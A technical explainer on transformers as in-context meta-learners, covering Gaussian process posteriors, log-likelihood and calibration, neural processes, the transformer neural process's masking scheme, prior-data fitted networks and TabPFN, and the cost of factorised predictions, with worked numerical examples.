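# Transformers as in-context meta-learners: few-shot prediction by sequence modelling and the reliability of its uncertainty estimates

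## Predicting a function from a few of its values

Few-shot prediction means estimating an unknown function at new inputs from a small number of its known values. For example, a chemist might measure a reaction's yield at five temperatures and want to predict it at a sixth. A neural network trained from scratch on those five measurements would probably do badly, because infinitely many curves pass through five points and little in the network favours the plausible ones. Meta-learning addresses this by first training the network on many similar tasks, say thousands of other reactions, so that it learns which curves are plausible and can handle a new reaction from a few examples. *Conditional Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Rosenbaum et al., 2018) describes this as a long phase of learning that extracts the statistics of a whole domain, followed by a short one that uses those statistics to identify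 a single function.

Some kinds of meta-learning still adjust the network's weights in the short phase, but in-context learning keeps them fixed. The examples enter as part of the input, and one pass through the network yields the prediction. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, can work this way on numerical data as well as on text. *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (Hassan, Loka and colleagues, 2025) lists neural processes, prior-data fitted networks (transformers trained on synthetic datasets) and foundation models for tables as members of one family, all of which adapt to a new task without retraining.

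A task's context points are its observed input-output pairs, and its target points are the inputs whose outputs the model has to predict. A few context points rarely determine the target outputs, so it is useful for the model to output the posterior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of a new output given the context, averaged over all functions that remain plausible. Nguyen and Grover (2022), in *Transformer Neural Processes*, stress the value of this distribution when predictions guide what to measure next. For example, Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of a process that takes a lot of time or money to run, and it needs estimates of where its predictions are weak.

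A prediction can be uncertain because the function is not fully known (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcomes are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty). More data would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

### The Gaussian process as a reference case

For one class of problems the posterior predictive distribution has an exact formula, which makes that class a good place to check what a trained network has learned. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Two ingredients specify it: a mean function, usually zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. A common choice is

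$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x')^2\right).$$

Values at nearby inputs then have a covariance close to 1, values three or more units apart are almost unrelated, and the functions are smooth.

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, suggest picturing prediction as a process of rejection: draw functions from the prior and throw away every one that misses the observed points. What survives is the posterior. Nobody has to carry this out, because conditioning a joint Gaussian has a closed form. With observed inputs $X$, noiseless observed values $f$ and a new input $x_*$, the prediction is Gaussian with

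$$m = k(x_*,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1} f, \qquad s^2 = k(x_*,x_*) - k(x_*,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}k(X,x_*).$$

As an example, we predict the value at $x=1$ from a single noiseless observation, $y=1$ at $x=0$. The covariance between the two values is $\exp(-1/2)=0.607$, and $K(X,X)$ is the number 1, so the mean is $0.607 \times 1 = 0.607$ and the variance is $1 - 0.607^2 = 0.632$. Before the observation the mean was 0 and the variance 1, so one point has moved the prediction more than halfway towards the observed value and removed about a third of the variance. A 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, is still very wide, running from −0.95 to 2.17. The variance is zero at $x=0$ and is back up to 0.98 at $x=2$.

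Even a strong correlation between two function values can leave considerable uncertainty when predicting one from the other. Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction to Gaussian Processes* gives an example with a covariance of 0.9 and an observed value of 1.2. The predicted mean is 1.08, and the range within one standard deviation of it is 0.64 to 1.52.

If the measurements have noise with variance 0.1, the observation counts for less, so the mean at $x=1$ drops to 0.551 and the variance of the function's value rises to 0.666. The next measurement at $x=1$ has variance 0.766 because it has its own noise. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2008) present this distinction as a choice between error bars that show what is known about the noiseless function and error bars that show what the next measurement will look like. In this example, the 0.666 is epistemic and the 0.1 is aleatoric.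 A Gaussian process reports the two parts separately, but if a network outputs only the total of 0.766, the parts cannot be recovered from that number.

The phrase "which more data would reduce" needs a qualification, because whether data help depends on where they come from. Repeated measurements of the function at $x=0$ hardly move the variance at $x=5$ from 1. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves the general point with an example in which all the training data sit at one input, where the labels are fair coin flips, and the label at a second input equals a hidden bit. Uncertainty about the bit is epistemic, since a single observation at the second input would reveal it, but no amount of data from the first input reduces it. Similarly, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model with more variables may explain what another model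 treats as aleatoric, or irreducible, noise.

### Scoring a predicted distribution

Each predicted distribution can be compared with only one observed outcome. The standard score for this comparison is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the observed value. Higher scores are better, and they can be positive because densities can exceed 1.

Suppose that a network, given the single noiseless observation above, predicts the right mean of 0.607 but a variance of only 0.1. If the true value is 0.607, the overconfident network scores 0.23 and the exact Gaussian process scores −0.69. If the true value is 2, the network scores −9.48 and the Gaussian process −2.23. Understating the variance therefore raises the score slightly when the predicted mean is close to the true value, but lowers it much more when the mean is far off.

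Averaged over all the outcomes that could occur, the loss has a name. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a true distribution $p$ to a model's distribution $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log p(y) - \log q(y)\right],$$

the average log-likelihood that a forecaster gives up by using $q$ in place of $p$. It is zero only when the two agree. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. For two Gaussians it has the closed form

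$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \log\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_p} + \frac{\sigma_p^2 + (\mu_p-\mu_q)^2}{2\sigma_q^2} - \frac12,$$

which comes to 1.74 nats for the overconfident network.

Minimising the expected negative log-likelihood on hidden values can teach a network to approximate Bayesian prediction. In each training example, a function is drawn from the prior, and the network sees a few of its values and predicts another that is hidden. Given what the network sees, the hidden value is a sample from the true posterior predictive distribution, even though nobody has computed that distribution. The expected loss equals the entropy of the true distribution plus the KL divergence from it to the model's. The entropy does not depend on the network's weights, so minimising the loss also minimises the divergence, as Hassan and colleagues note for any fixed set of context points. The argument assumes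 that the network is flexible enough to represent the true distribution and that the optimiser finds it, and it covers only tasks drawn from the training distribution.

Calibration is a more direct check on a model's uncertainty estimates. A model is calibrated if events to which it assigns probability 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Coverage is the corresponding measure for intervals, and it is how often an interval stated at, say, 95% contains the true value. In this example, the overconfident network's 95% intervals would contain the true value only about 56% of the time.

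Good coverage alone does not show that a network predicts well. If a network ignores the context and always predicts mean 0 and variance 1, its 95% intervals still cover the truth exactly 95% of the time over many functions drawn from the prior. However, its log-likelihood at $x=1$ is 0.23 nats lower on average because it does not use the observation at $x=0$.

### Neural processes before transformers

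Training a network can be useful even when exact Gaussian process prediction is possible, for two reasons. Exact prediction takes time that grows with the cube of the number of points, and it requires somebody to choose a kernel, which may describe real data poorly.

Garnelo and colleagues replaced both with learned components. In their conditional neural process, a small network, the encoder, turns each context pair into a vector, and the model averages these vectors into one summary. A second network, the decoder, takes the summary and a target input and outputs a mean and a variance. Because an average does not depend on the order of its terms, the prediction does not depend on the order of the context pairs. The running time grows only in proportion to the total number of context and target points. To train the model, the researchers drew a function, picked a random subset of its points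 as context, and adjusted the weights to raise the log-likelihood of all the points, including the context points.

On curves drawn from a Gaussian process, the network was compared with a Gaussian process that had the correct kernel settings, which no method can beat on average. The network's means and variances were less smooth but followed the exact ones reasonably well, and its uncertainty shrank as context points were added. It also handled curves whose kernel settings switched partway along, which required changing only the training data. Images of handwritten digits were treated as functions from pixel position to brightness. Given one uninformative black pixel at the edge, the network predicted roughly the average of all digits, as a good prior should. A noiseless Gaussian process passes through every point it has observed, but the network failed to reproduce the image exactly even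 with every pixel in the context, because its single fixed-length summary loses detail.

Another limitation of the design is that it outputs a separate Gaussian for each target, with no covariances between them. In the one-observation example, the values at $x=1$ and $x=1.1$ have a correlation of 0.997 under the exact posterior. A conditional neural process would draw the two independently, so a curve sampled this way jumps from one input to the next even if every mean and variance is right.

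Independence sits awkwardly with the way these models update, too. If two outputs are independent given the context, then learning one should leave the prediction for the other alone. But move the learned point into the context, run the encoder again, and the prediction changes. Young (2026), in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, measures this change as a KL divergence and proves that, under mild conditions on the encoder and decoder, it shrinks as $1/n^2$ with $n$ context points. In a simple linear case with all constants set to 1 the worst value is $2/(n+1)^2$, which is 0.0002 nats at a hundred points and 0.08 at four. The few-shot setting comes off worst. I would be wrong, however, to read the gap as pure error

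An exact Gaussian process also changes its prediction when a point arrives, and Young concedes that a gap of zero would mean the model did not respond to new evidence. The model's change counts as inconsistency only because its own joint distribution did not allow for it.

The latent neural process, which Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Processes*, introduced the same year, addresses the missing covariances. It adds a latent variable $z$, a random vector that nobody observes and that stands for the whole function. Draw one $z$, feed it to the decoder at every target input, and the outputs belong to a single coherent curve; draw another and a different curve comes out. The price appears in the likelihood. With $C$ for the context and $x_T, y_T$ for the target inputs and outputs,

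$$p(y_T \mid x_T, C) = \int p(y_T \mid x_T, z)\,p(z \mid C)\,dz.$$

The decoder is a nonlinear network, so this integral has no closed form, and training cannot maximise its logarithm directly. The way round is to introduce a tractable distribution $q(z \mid C,T)$, which another network computes from the context and the targets together (the targets' outputs are available during training). Multiply and divide by $q$ inside the integral, then use the fact that the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

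$$\log p(y_T \mid x_T, C) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid C,T)}\left[\log p(y_T \mid x_T, z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid C,T)\,\|\,p(z \mid C)\right).$$

Training maximises the right-hand side, the evidence lower bound. The bound is below the true log-likelihood by exactly the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior over $z$, so when $q$ is a poor approximation, training optimises something other than the likelihood. Since $p(z \mid C)$ is also intractable, training replaces it with the network's own $q(z \mid C)$, which is a further approximation.

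Nguyen and Grover object that a better bound does not guarantee a meaningful latent variable, and that neural processes tend to underfit. Their measurements support the second point. On curves from Gaussian processes with the kind of kernel used above, the conditional version reached a log-likelihood of 0.26 and the latent version 0.27, so the latent variable barely improved the score. Versions that replaced the plain average with attention reached 0.79 and 0.81, although Nguyen and Grover add that attentive neural processes tend to be overconfident.

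### Attention, masks and the cache

Attention is the central operation of the transformer. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each of which starts as a vector. In text a token is a word or a piece of one; in few-shot prediction it can stand for a data point. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, set out the computation. Learned linear maps turn each token's vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that a token with query $q$ gives to token $t$ is

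$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top k_u/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and the output is the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$. If two tokens have scaled scores of 2 and 0, they receive weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A transformer runs several such operations in parallel and stacks many layers of them, with small networks in between that process each token by itself.

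Attention resembles a Gaussian process, whose predicted mean is also a weighted combination of observed outputs, with weights that depend on how the inputs relate. Unlike a plain average, attention lets each target draw on the context points most relevant to it. The match with the Gaussian process is not exact, because attention weights always sum to 1. A target that attends to a single context point therefore gives it weight 1 at any distance, and other parts of the network must produce the shrinkage from 1 to 0.607.

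The weighted average does not depend on a token's position in the sequence. This is a defect for language, so language models usually add a positional encoding, a vector that represents the token's position, to the token's own vector. Phuong and Hutter note that without it, the model would treat a sentence as a bag of words. Context points have no natural order, so the model should treat them as a bag.

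A mask restricts which tokens can attend to which by setting the scores of disallowed pairs to minus infinity, so that their attention weights become zero. A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, while a bidirectional context mask lets all context points attend to one another. A causal mask makes the representations depend on the order of the points even without positional encodings, because the first point's representation draws only on that point, while the last point's draws on all of them.

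The reason to use a causal mask on data with no order is mostly speed. Under a causal mask, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not depend on later ones, as *Lexico* (2024) explains, so a program can store them in a key-value cache and reuse them. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) reports that this reduces the operations per new token from order $T^2$ to order $T$, for a sequence of length $T$. With a bidirectional mask, adding a point to the context changes the representations of all the others from the first layer's output onwards, so the stored keys and values in later layers can no longer be reused. Hassan and colleagues give the computation needed to generate $K$ predictions one after another from $N$ context points as order $K(N+K)^2$, since the model has to encode the whole growing set again at each step.

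### One prediction after another

Generating outputs one at a time rests on the chain rule of probability, which splits a joint probability into successive predictions:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n) = p(y_1)\,p(y_2 \mid y_1)\cdots p(y_n \mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}).$$

Language models use the chain rule of probability to assign a probability to a whole text by predicting each token from the ones before. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the score of a joint prediction is the sum of the one-step scores. The product captures dependence between values even when every factor is a simple one-dimensional distribution. In the running example, the value at $x=1.1$ has variance 0.702 given only the observation at $x=0$, and 0.005 once the value at $x=1$ is also known.

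The rule holds for any order of the variables. Predicting at $x=1$ and then at $x=1.1$ gives the same joint distribution as predicting in the reverse order. For the Gaussian process, the two successive variances multiply to 0.0030 in either order. The orders agree because all the factors come from a single joint distribution. A network that learns each one-step prediction from examples has no such distribution built in, so the joint distribution it gives for the same points can depend on the order.

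## Turning a set of evaluations into a sequence

The transformer neural process (TNP), which Nguyen and Grover proposed in 2022, is a network of this kind: it learns one-step predictions and multiplies them together. Each training task is a function with known values at $N$ inputs. Nguyen and Grover write the $N$ input-output pairs as a sequence, draw a random number $m$, and treat the first $m$ pairs as context points and the other $N-m$ as target points. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise

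$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i>m}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i,\,D_{i-1})\Big],$$

where $D_{i-1}$ stands for the first $i-1$ input-output pairs and the average runs over functions, inputs and values of $m$. With five points and two of them as context, the sum has three terms: the score for $y_3$ given two earlier pairs, for $y_4$ given three, and for $y_5$ given four.

By the chain rule, this sum is the joint log-likelihood of all the target outputs, except that each factor should strictly depend on all $N$ inputs, including the later ones. The later inputs can be left out if they are chosen independently of the function, because their locations then give no information about the current value. Nguyen and Grover pick the inputs at random, so this condition holds.

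In the experiments on curves, each training step used 16 functions drawn from Gaussian processes, with 6 to 49 points per function and at least 3 of them as context. The kernel's output scale and its length scale, which sets how quickly a function varies, differed between functions. Because the number of context points $m$ also varies, a single network learns to predict from contexts of many sizes. The model has no latent variable, so training maximises the likelihood directly rather than a lower bound on it.

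### From log loss to the posterior predictive distribution

A network with the lowest possible log loss outputs the posterior predictive distribution. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, give a short derivation of this fact for a single prediction. Write $D$ for the pairs that the network has as context, $x$ for the new input, $p$ for the true posterior predictive distribution and $q_\theta$ for the network's prediction. The expected loss is

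$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x,D)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{D,x}\left[-\int p(y\mid x,D)\,\log q_\theta(y\mid x,D)\,dy\right]=\mathbb{E}_{D,x}\left[H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)\right],$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of $p(\cdot\mid x,D)$. The first step groups the training tasks by their context. Among all tasks that happen to produce the context $D$, the hidden outputs follow $p(y\mid x,D)$. Only the KL divergence depends on the weights. The same argument applies to every term in the TNP's sum, with $D_{i-1}$ as $D$.

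For example, a bag might hold equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Each training task groups two tosses of a coin drawn from the bag, and the network predicts the second toss from the first. After a head, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 that the coin favours heads, so the probability of another head is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. The network never performs this calculation during training, but 82% of the tasks that start with a head continue with another. Predicting 0.82 after a head gives an average loss of 0.471 nats, while predicting 0.9, as if the coin were certain to favour heads, gives an average loss of 0.501 nats.

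The conclusion requires a network that can output the true distribution, and Nguyen and Grover's network often cannot, because each of its one-step predictions is a single Gaussian. A single Gaussian would be exact for a Gaussian process with a known kernel, but they varied the kernel settings, so the exact prediction is a mixture of many Gaussians, one for each plausible setting. The best single Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the mixture but can still be a poor approximation to it. For example, suppose the next value is equally likely to be near −1 or near 1, with variance 0.1 around each. The Gaussian with the lowest expected loss has mean 0 and variance 1.1, so its density is highest at 0, where the value almost never falls.

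Training also needs enough tasks. A simulator can supply new ones at every step, so Müller and colleagues say that their training cannot overfit and that any improvement in the loss brings the network closer to the exact posterior. However, it gets closer only on average over contexts. If one context in 10,000 is unusual and the network's prediction for it is off by one nat, the average loss rises by only 0.0001 nats. A network with a very low loss can therefore still give bad uncertainty estimates in rare cases. Training on a fixed collection of real functions, as Nguyen and Grover did with images of faces and handwriting, is riskier still because the network may memorise the functions.

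The guarantee covers only test tasks that match the training distribution in both context size and kind of function. In their curve experiments, Nguyen and Grover never trained the network to predict from fewer than three points.

Trained transformers can come very close to exact answers where these can be computed. Müller and colleagues trained one on a Gaussian process with fixed kernel settings. Given two observations, its means and 95% intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. Its loss also stayed close to the optimum on datasets of up to 2,000 points with five input variables, and the gap shrank as they trained on more datasets. *Universal priors* (2026) tests a harder problem, in which the model has to infer the prior from the data. With only 2, 5 or 10 candidate priors, the exact Bayesian estimate can be computed. The difference between the transformer's estimates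 and the exact ones was small compared with the exact method's own excess error.

### Why a GPT-style transformer does not fit

An obvious network for this objective is a GPT-style transformer with a causal mask and positional encodings. It would treat each input and each output as a separate token, so the sequence would be $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on.

The model has to match each output to its input. A rising line through (0, 0) and (1, 1) and a falling line through (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give the inputs 0 and 1 and the outputs 0 and 1, so attention that ignores position receives the same four tokens for both. Positional encodings solve this, because the model can learn that an output belongs to the input just before it. However, they also mark the order of the pairs, so swapping two pairs can change the prediction. Nguyen and Grover point out that the causal mask also makes the order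 matter.

### Joined tokens and padded tokens

Nguyen and Grover solve this by concatenating $x_i$ and $y_i$ into one vector, which becomes a single token. The rising line then gives the tokens (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the falling line gives (0, 1) and (1, 0). The model can therefore do without positional encodings.

Nguyen and Grover also tested a design that computed the attention weights from the inputs alone and used the context outputs only as the values to average. On curves of the same kind as those in training, its log-likelihood was 0.12, with large differences between training runs, against 1.39 for joined tokens in the version of the TNP that predicts each target separately. They explain that a model that cannot attend to whole input-output pairs cannot identify which function the pairs came from. This fits how Gaussian processes work, because the weights on the observed outputs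 depend only on the inputs when the kernel is known, but when the kernel settings vary from task to task, the outputs carry evidence about those settings and the weights should respond to it.

The joined token $(x_4,y_4)$ contains $y_4$, so the model cannot use it to predict $y_4$. Nguyen and Grover therefore add a padded token $(x_i,0)$ for each target point, with a zero in place of the output. The full sequence has $2N-m$ tokens, starting with the joined tokens of all $N$ points and ending with the padded tokens of the $N-m$ target points. The model predicts $y_i$ from the final vector of the padded token $(x_i,0)$.

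A padded token at $x$ looks exactly like a real observation of 0 at $x$. This seems to do little harm. When Nguyen and Grover removed the ambiguity by giving context points and padded tokens separate embedding networks, the log-likelihood was 1.38, almost the same as before.

### The mask

Three rules determine which tokens can attend to which:

- A context token attends to all context tokens.
- A target token $(x_i,y_i)$ attends to all context tokens, to the earlier target tokens and to itself.
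- A padded token $(x_i,0)$ attends to all context tokens and to the target tokens before $(x_i,y_i)$.

With $N=5$ and $m=2$ there are eight tokens, which the mask below labels A to H. A 1 means that the token in that row attends to the token in that column.

| Token | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $(x_1,y_1)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: $(x_2,y_2)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
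| C: $(x_3,y_3)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: $(x_4,y_4)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: $(x_5,y_5)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F: $(x_3,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G: $(x_4,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H: $(x_5,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row for $(x_4,0)$ shows that the prediction of $y_4$ uses the two context points and $(x_3,y_3)$. Information can also travel indirectly over several layers, but $y_4$ cannot reach its own prediction this way, because none of the three tokens that $(x_4,0)$ attends to can attend to $(x_4,y_4)$. Training can therefore score all three predictions in one pass, conditioning each on the true earlier outputs. On a new task those outputs are unavailable, so the model has to generate them one at a time.

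The last three columns are empty because no token attends to a padded token. The token $(x_5,y_5)$ does not influence any prediction because only $(x_5,y_5)$ itself attends to it.

### Context invariance and target equivariance

Nguyen and Grover ask for two properties. Let $C$ be the ordered list of the $m$ context pairs, and let $x_T$ and $y_T$ be the ordered lists of target inputs and target outputs. Putting $\pi$ in front of a list means rearranging it by the permutation $\pi$. A model has context invariance if, for every $m$ and every permutation $\pi$ of the context points,

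$$p_\theta(y_T\mid x_T,\,\pi C)=p_\theta(y_T\mid x_T,\,C).$$

In words, reordering the context points leaves the prediction unchanged. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the same property for a single next output and calls it conditional permutation invariance.

A model has target equivariance if, for every $m$ and every permutation $\pi$ of the target points,

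$$p_\theta(\pi y_T\mid \pi x_T,\,C)=p_\theta(y_T\mid x_T,\,C).$$

Here each output moves with its input, so both sides give the density of the same outcome. For a model that outputs a list of means and variances, this property means that reordering the target inputs reorders the list in the same way without changing its entries.

The TNP's predictions don't depend on the order of the context points because of both its mask and its lack of positional encodings. All context tokens attend to one another, so swapping two context points only swaps their vectors after each layer. Every target or padded token then takes a weighted sum over the whole context, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. The mask would not be enough if the tokens included positional encodings, although Nguyen and Grover credit the masking scheme. The TNP can omit these encodings because each context token already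 joins an input with its output.

Target equivariance is harder to secure because the mask makes each prediction depend on the order of the target points. The token $(x_4,0)$ attends to $(x_3,y_3)$, but $(x_3,0)$ does not attend to $(x_4,y_4)$. Swapping the third and fourth points therefore changes the information available for both predictions, and the architecture does not guarantee that the product of the two densities stays the same. To address this, Nguyen and Grover average the joint density over all orders of the target points. Three targets have 6 orders, but ten have 3,628,800, so in practice they average over a random sample, and the property holds exactly only in the limit of many sampled orders. Their two simpler versions of the model leave the target tokens out of the sequence and satisfy the property exactly.

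Context invariance also fails across the boundary between context and targets. The prediction of $y_5$ from four earlier points should be the same whether $m$ is 2 or 4. But all four points attend to one another when $m=4$, whereas the first two do not attend to the third and fourth when $m=2$. The network therefore computes the same quantity in two different ways, and only training can make the results agree.

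### Should a padded token attend to itself?

In the table, the entry where the row and column for $(x_4,0)$ meet is 0, so this padded token does not attend to itself. Mittal and colleagues call this an error in Nguyen and Grover's design and say that Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, corrected it. Their description fits the published rules if "target point" means the padded token, since the real target tokens do attend to themselves. Ye and Namkoong present their change as an improvement, without calling the original an error. They argue that a padded token should be able to use information at its own position as well as at earlier ones, and they report better predictions, especially with a short or empty context.

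The missing entry does not hide $x_4$ from the model. In simplified form, an attention layer turns a token's vector $h$ into

$$h' = h+\sum_t \alpha_t v_t,$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens that it attends to. The input $x_4$ enters this formula in two places. The query vector, which the layer computes from $h$, determines the weights $\alpha_t$. The residual connection, which is the $h$ at the front, carries the token's own vector on to the next layer. Nguyen and Grover describe transformers with residual connections, so their padded tokens keep $x_4$ throughout.

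The change matters more when the context is of little use. Attention weights sum to 1, so a padded token that cannot attend to itself must put all its weight on other points, however distant. With self-attention, it can keep most of the weight for itself. If a single distant context point has a score of −3 and the token's own score is 0, the context point receives a weight of 0.05 instead of 1. Other parts of the network can learn to discount a distant point, so self-attention is probably a convenience here. A small drawback is that the padded token enters its own average as if it were an observation of 0.

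If the context is empty, however, the first padded token has nothing to attend to, and the formula for its weights divides zero by zero. Nguyen and Grover avoid this by always training with at least three context points. Ye and Namkoong start predicting with no context, so their model needs self-attention or some substitute for it. This probably explains part of the gain they saw with short contexts.

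The choice of mask does not affect context invariance or target equivariance. *MultiModalPFN* (2026) describes the same omission in TabPFN, a widely used model for tables, whose test rows attend only to training rows. Calling the omission an error therefore seems too strong. The original mask is unsuitable for predicting without any context and perhaps awkward for very short contexts, but it is workable for the tasks on which Nguyen and Grover used it.

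### Prior-data fitted networks

Müller and colleagues developed prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) at about the same time. A PFN is a transformer trained on synthetic datasets drawn from a chosen prior, so that one forward pass approximates Bayesian prediction under that prior. Nguyen and Grover describe the method as very similar to theirs. Like the TNP, a PFN has no positional encodings, and its context points all attend to one another. It forms each context token by adding an encoding of $x$ to an encoding of $y$, whereas the TNP concatenates them.

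The main structural difference is that a PFN's sequence never contains target outputs. Each prediction depends only on the context and its own input, so the predictions are target-equivariant without averaging. The drawback is that the prediction is factorised, so it treats the target outputs as independent given the context.

PFNs also require less of the prior than the usual methods of approximate Bayesian inference. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior, needs a formula for the posterior's density up to a constant. Variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, needs the joint density of the data and the unknowns. A PFN needs only a program that generates datasets. For example, Müller and colleagues built a prior over neural networks of unknown architecture. Their program picks an architecture and its weights, feeds random inputs through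 the network and records the outputs.

A PFN for regression avoids the limits of a single Gaussian by outputting a histogram, which Müller and colleagues call a Riemann distribution. They divide the possible outputs into buckets that are equally probable under the prior, and the network assigns a probability to each. The density in each bucket is its probability divided by its width, so a probability of 0.02 in a bucket of width 0.05 gives a density of 0.4. Half of a normal distribution at each end covers extreme values. With enough buckets, a histogram can approximate almost any density, including the one with two peaks at −1 and 1.

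Müller and colleagues tested how much these choices matter for fitting a Gaussian process. Replacing the usual Gaussian output with the histogram helped considerably. Removing the positional encodings helped less, and the benefit grew only slowly with sequence length. A transformer with positional encodings can apparently learn from randomly ordered training data that order is mostly irrelevant, at least well enough that its average loss on short sequences suffers little. The test does not measure how much an individual prediction changes when the context is reordered.

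For a Gaussian process with unknown kernel settings, where no exact formula exists, the PFN reached a better log-likelihood than two standard approximations. It was over 200 times faster than fitting a single best kernel and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo. These speedups exclude the PFN's training, which took at most a few days on one graphics processor and does not need to be repeated for later datasets from the same prior.

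Müller and colleagues also tested PFNs on 20 real classification datasets, with 30 labelled rows for each prediction problem. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The error was 0.025 for the PFN with the neural-network prior, 0.066 for XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, and 0.089 for a conventional Bayesian neural network. The argument from log loss does not guarantee this result, because real datasets do not come from a synthetic prior. But Müller and colleagues had tuned the prior on six other real datasets, which presumably made it more realistic.

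### TabPFN

TabPFN is the best-known descendant of this work. It treats the labelled rows of a table as context points and the unlabelled rows as target points. According to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the original version learned from synthetic tables, some generated by simulated causal systems and others by random neural networks. TabPFN can make predictions for a new table without further training.

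The second version changed the token layout. A row with $d$ features now becomes $d+1$ tokens, one for each feature and one for the label (*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, 2026). Rows to be predicted get a dummy label, like the zero in a padded token. Attention alternates between the features of a row and the rows of the table. MultiModalPFN states that this design makes the model invariant to the order of both rows and features. This may not hold for features, because the model also adds perturbations to their embeddings to tell them apart. If these perturbations depend on a column's position, swapping two columns can change the prediction.

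With $N_c$ labelled rows and $N_q$ rows to predict, attention across rows takes a number of operations proportional to $N_c^2+N_cN_q$. The $N_c^2$ part does not depend on the rows to predict, so recent versions can compute it once and store the result. With a bidirectional context mask, the stored result can be reused while the context stays fixed but must be recomputed when the context grows.

The size limits have risen quickly. The Prior Labs team's *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a model for up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 features. TabPFN-3 followed in May 2026 with up to a million rows and 200 features, according to Prior Labs' *Changelog* (2026). *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) explains that TabPFN-3 reaches that size by replacing the alternating attention with a design that compresses each row before comparing rows. In-context learning thus takes place between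 whole rows again, much as it does between joined tokens in the TNP. Prior Labs released the newest model, TabPFN-3.5, in September 2026 with support for up to 20,000 features. tidymodels (2026), a project that maintains modelling packages for R, lists TabPFN-3.5 as the default in TabPFN's Python library.

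## Separate predictions and joint predictions

A model can predict every single value of a function correctly and still predict the function as a whole badly. In the running example, with one noiseless observation of $y=1$ at $x=0$, the exact Gaussian process gives a mean of 0.607 and a variance of 0.632 at $x=1$, and a mean of 0.325 and a variance of 0.895 at $x=1.5$. The functions are smooth, so a curve that is unusually high at one of these inputs is usually high at the other too. The covariance of the two values given the observation is

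$$k(1,1.5)-k(1,0)\,k(0,1.5)=0.8825-0.6065\times0.3247=0.6856,$$

and dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of about 0.91.

Even if all four numbers above are correct, a factorised prediction sets the covariance to zero. It therefore gives a 25% probability that both values lie above their means, when the true probability is 43%. It gets the expected sum of the two values right, because that depends only on the means, but it puts the variance of the sum at 1.53 when the true variance is 2.90.

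The chain rule gives the cost in log-likelihood. Let $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ be the two variances and $\rho$ the correlation. Both predictions score the first value equally well. For the second value, the joint prediction can use the first, which reduces the variance from $\sigma_2^2$ to $\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)$. The factorised prediction stays at $\sigma_2^2$. A Gaussian prediction with the right mean and variance $s^2$ has an average log-likelihood of $-\tfrac12\log(2\pi e s^2)$, so the factorised prediction loses

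$$-\tfrac12\log\big(2\pi e\,\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)\big)+\tfrac12\log\big(2\pi e\,\sigma_2^2\big)=-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2).$$

With $\rho=0.91$ this loss is about 0.89 nats. It equals the KL divergence from the exact joint distribution to the factorised one. The loss is only 0.14 nats at a correlation of 0.5, but it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, and for targets at $x=1$ and $x=1.1$ it is 2.50 nats. With more than two targets the formula becomes $-\tfrac12\log\det R$, where $R$ is the targets' correlation matrix.

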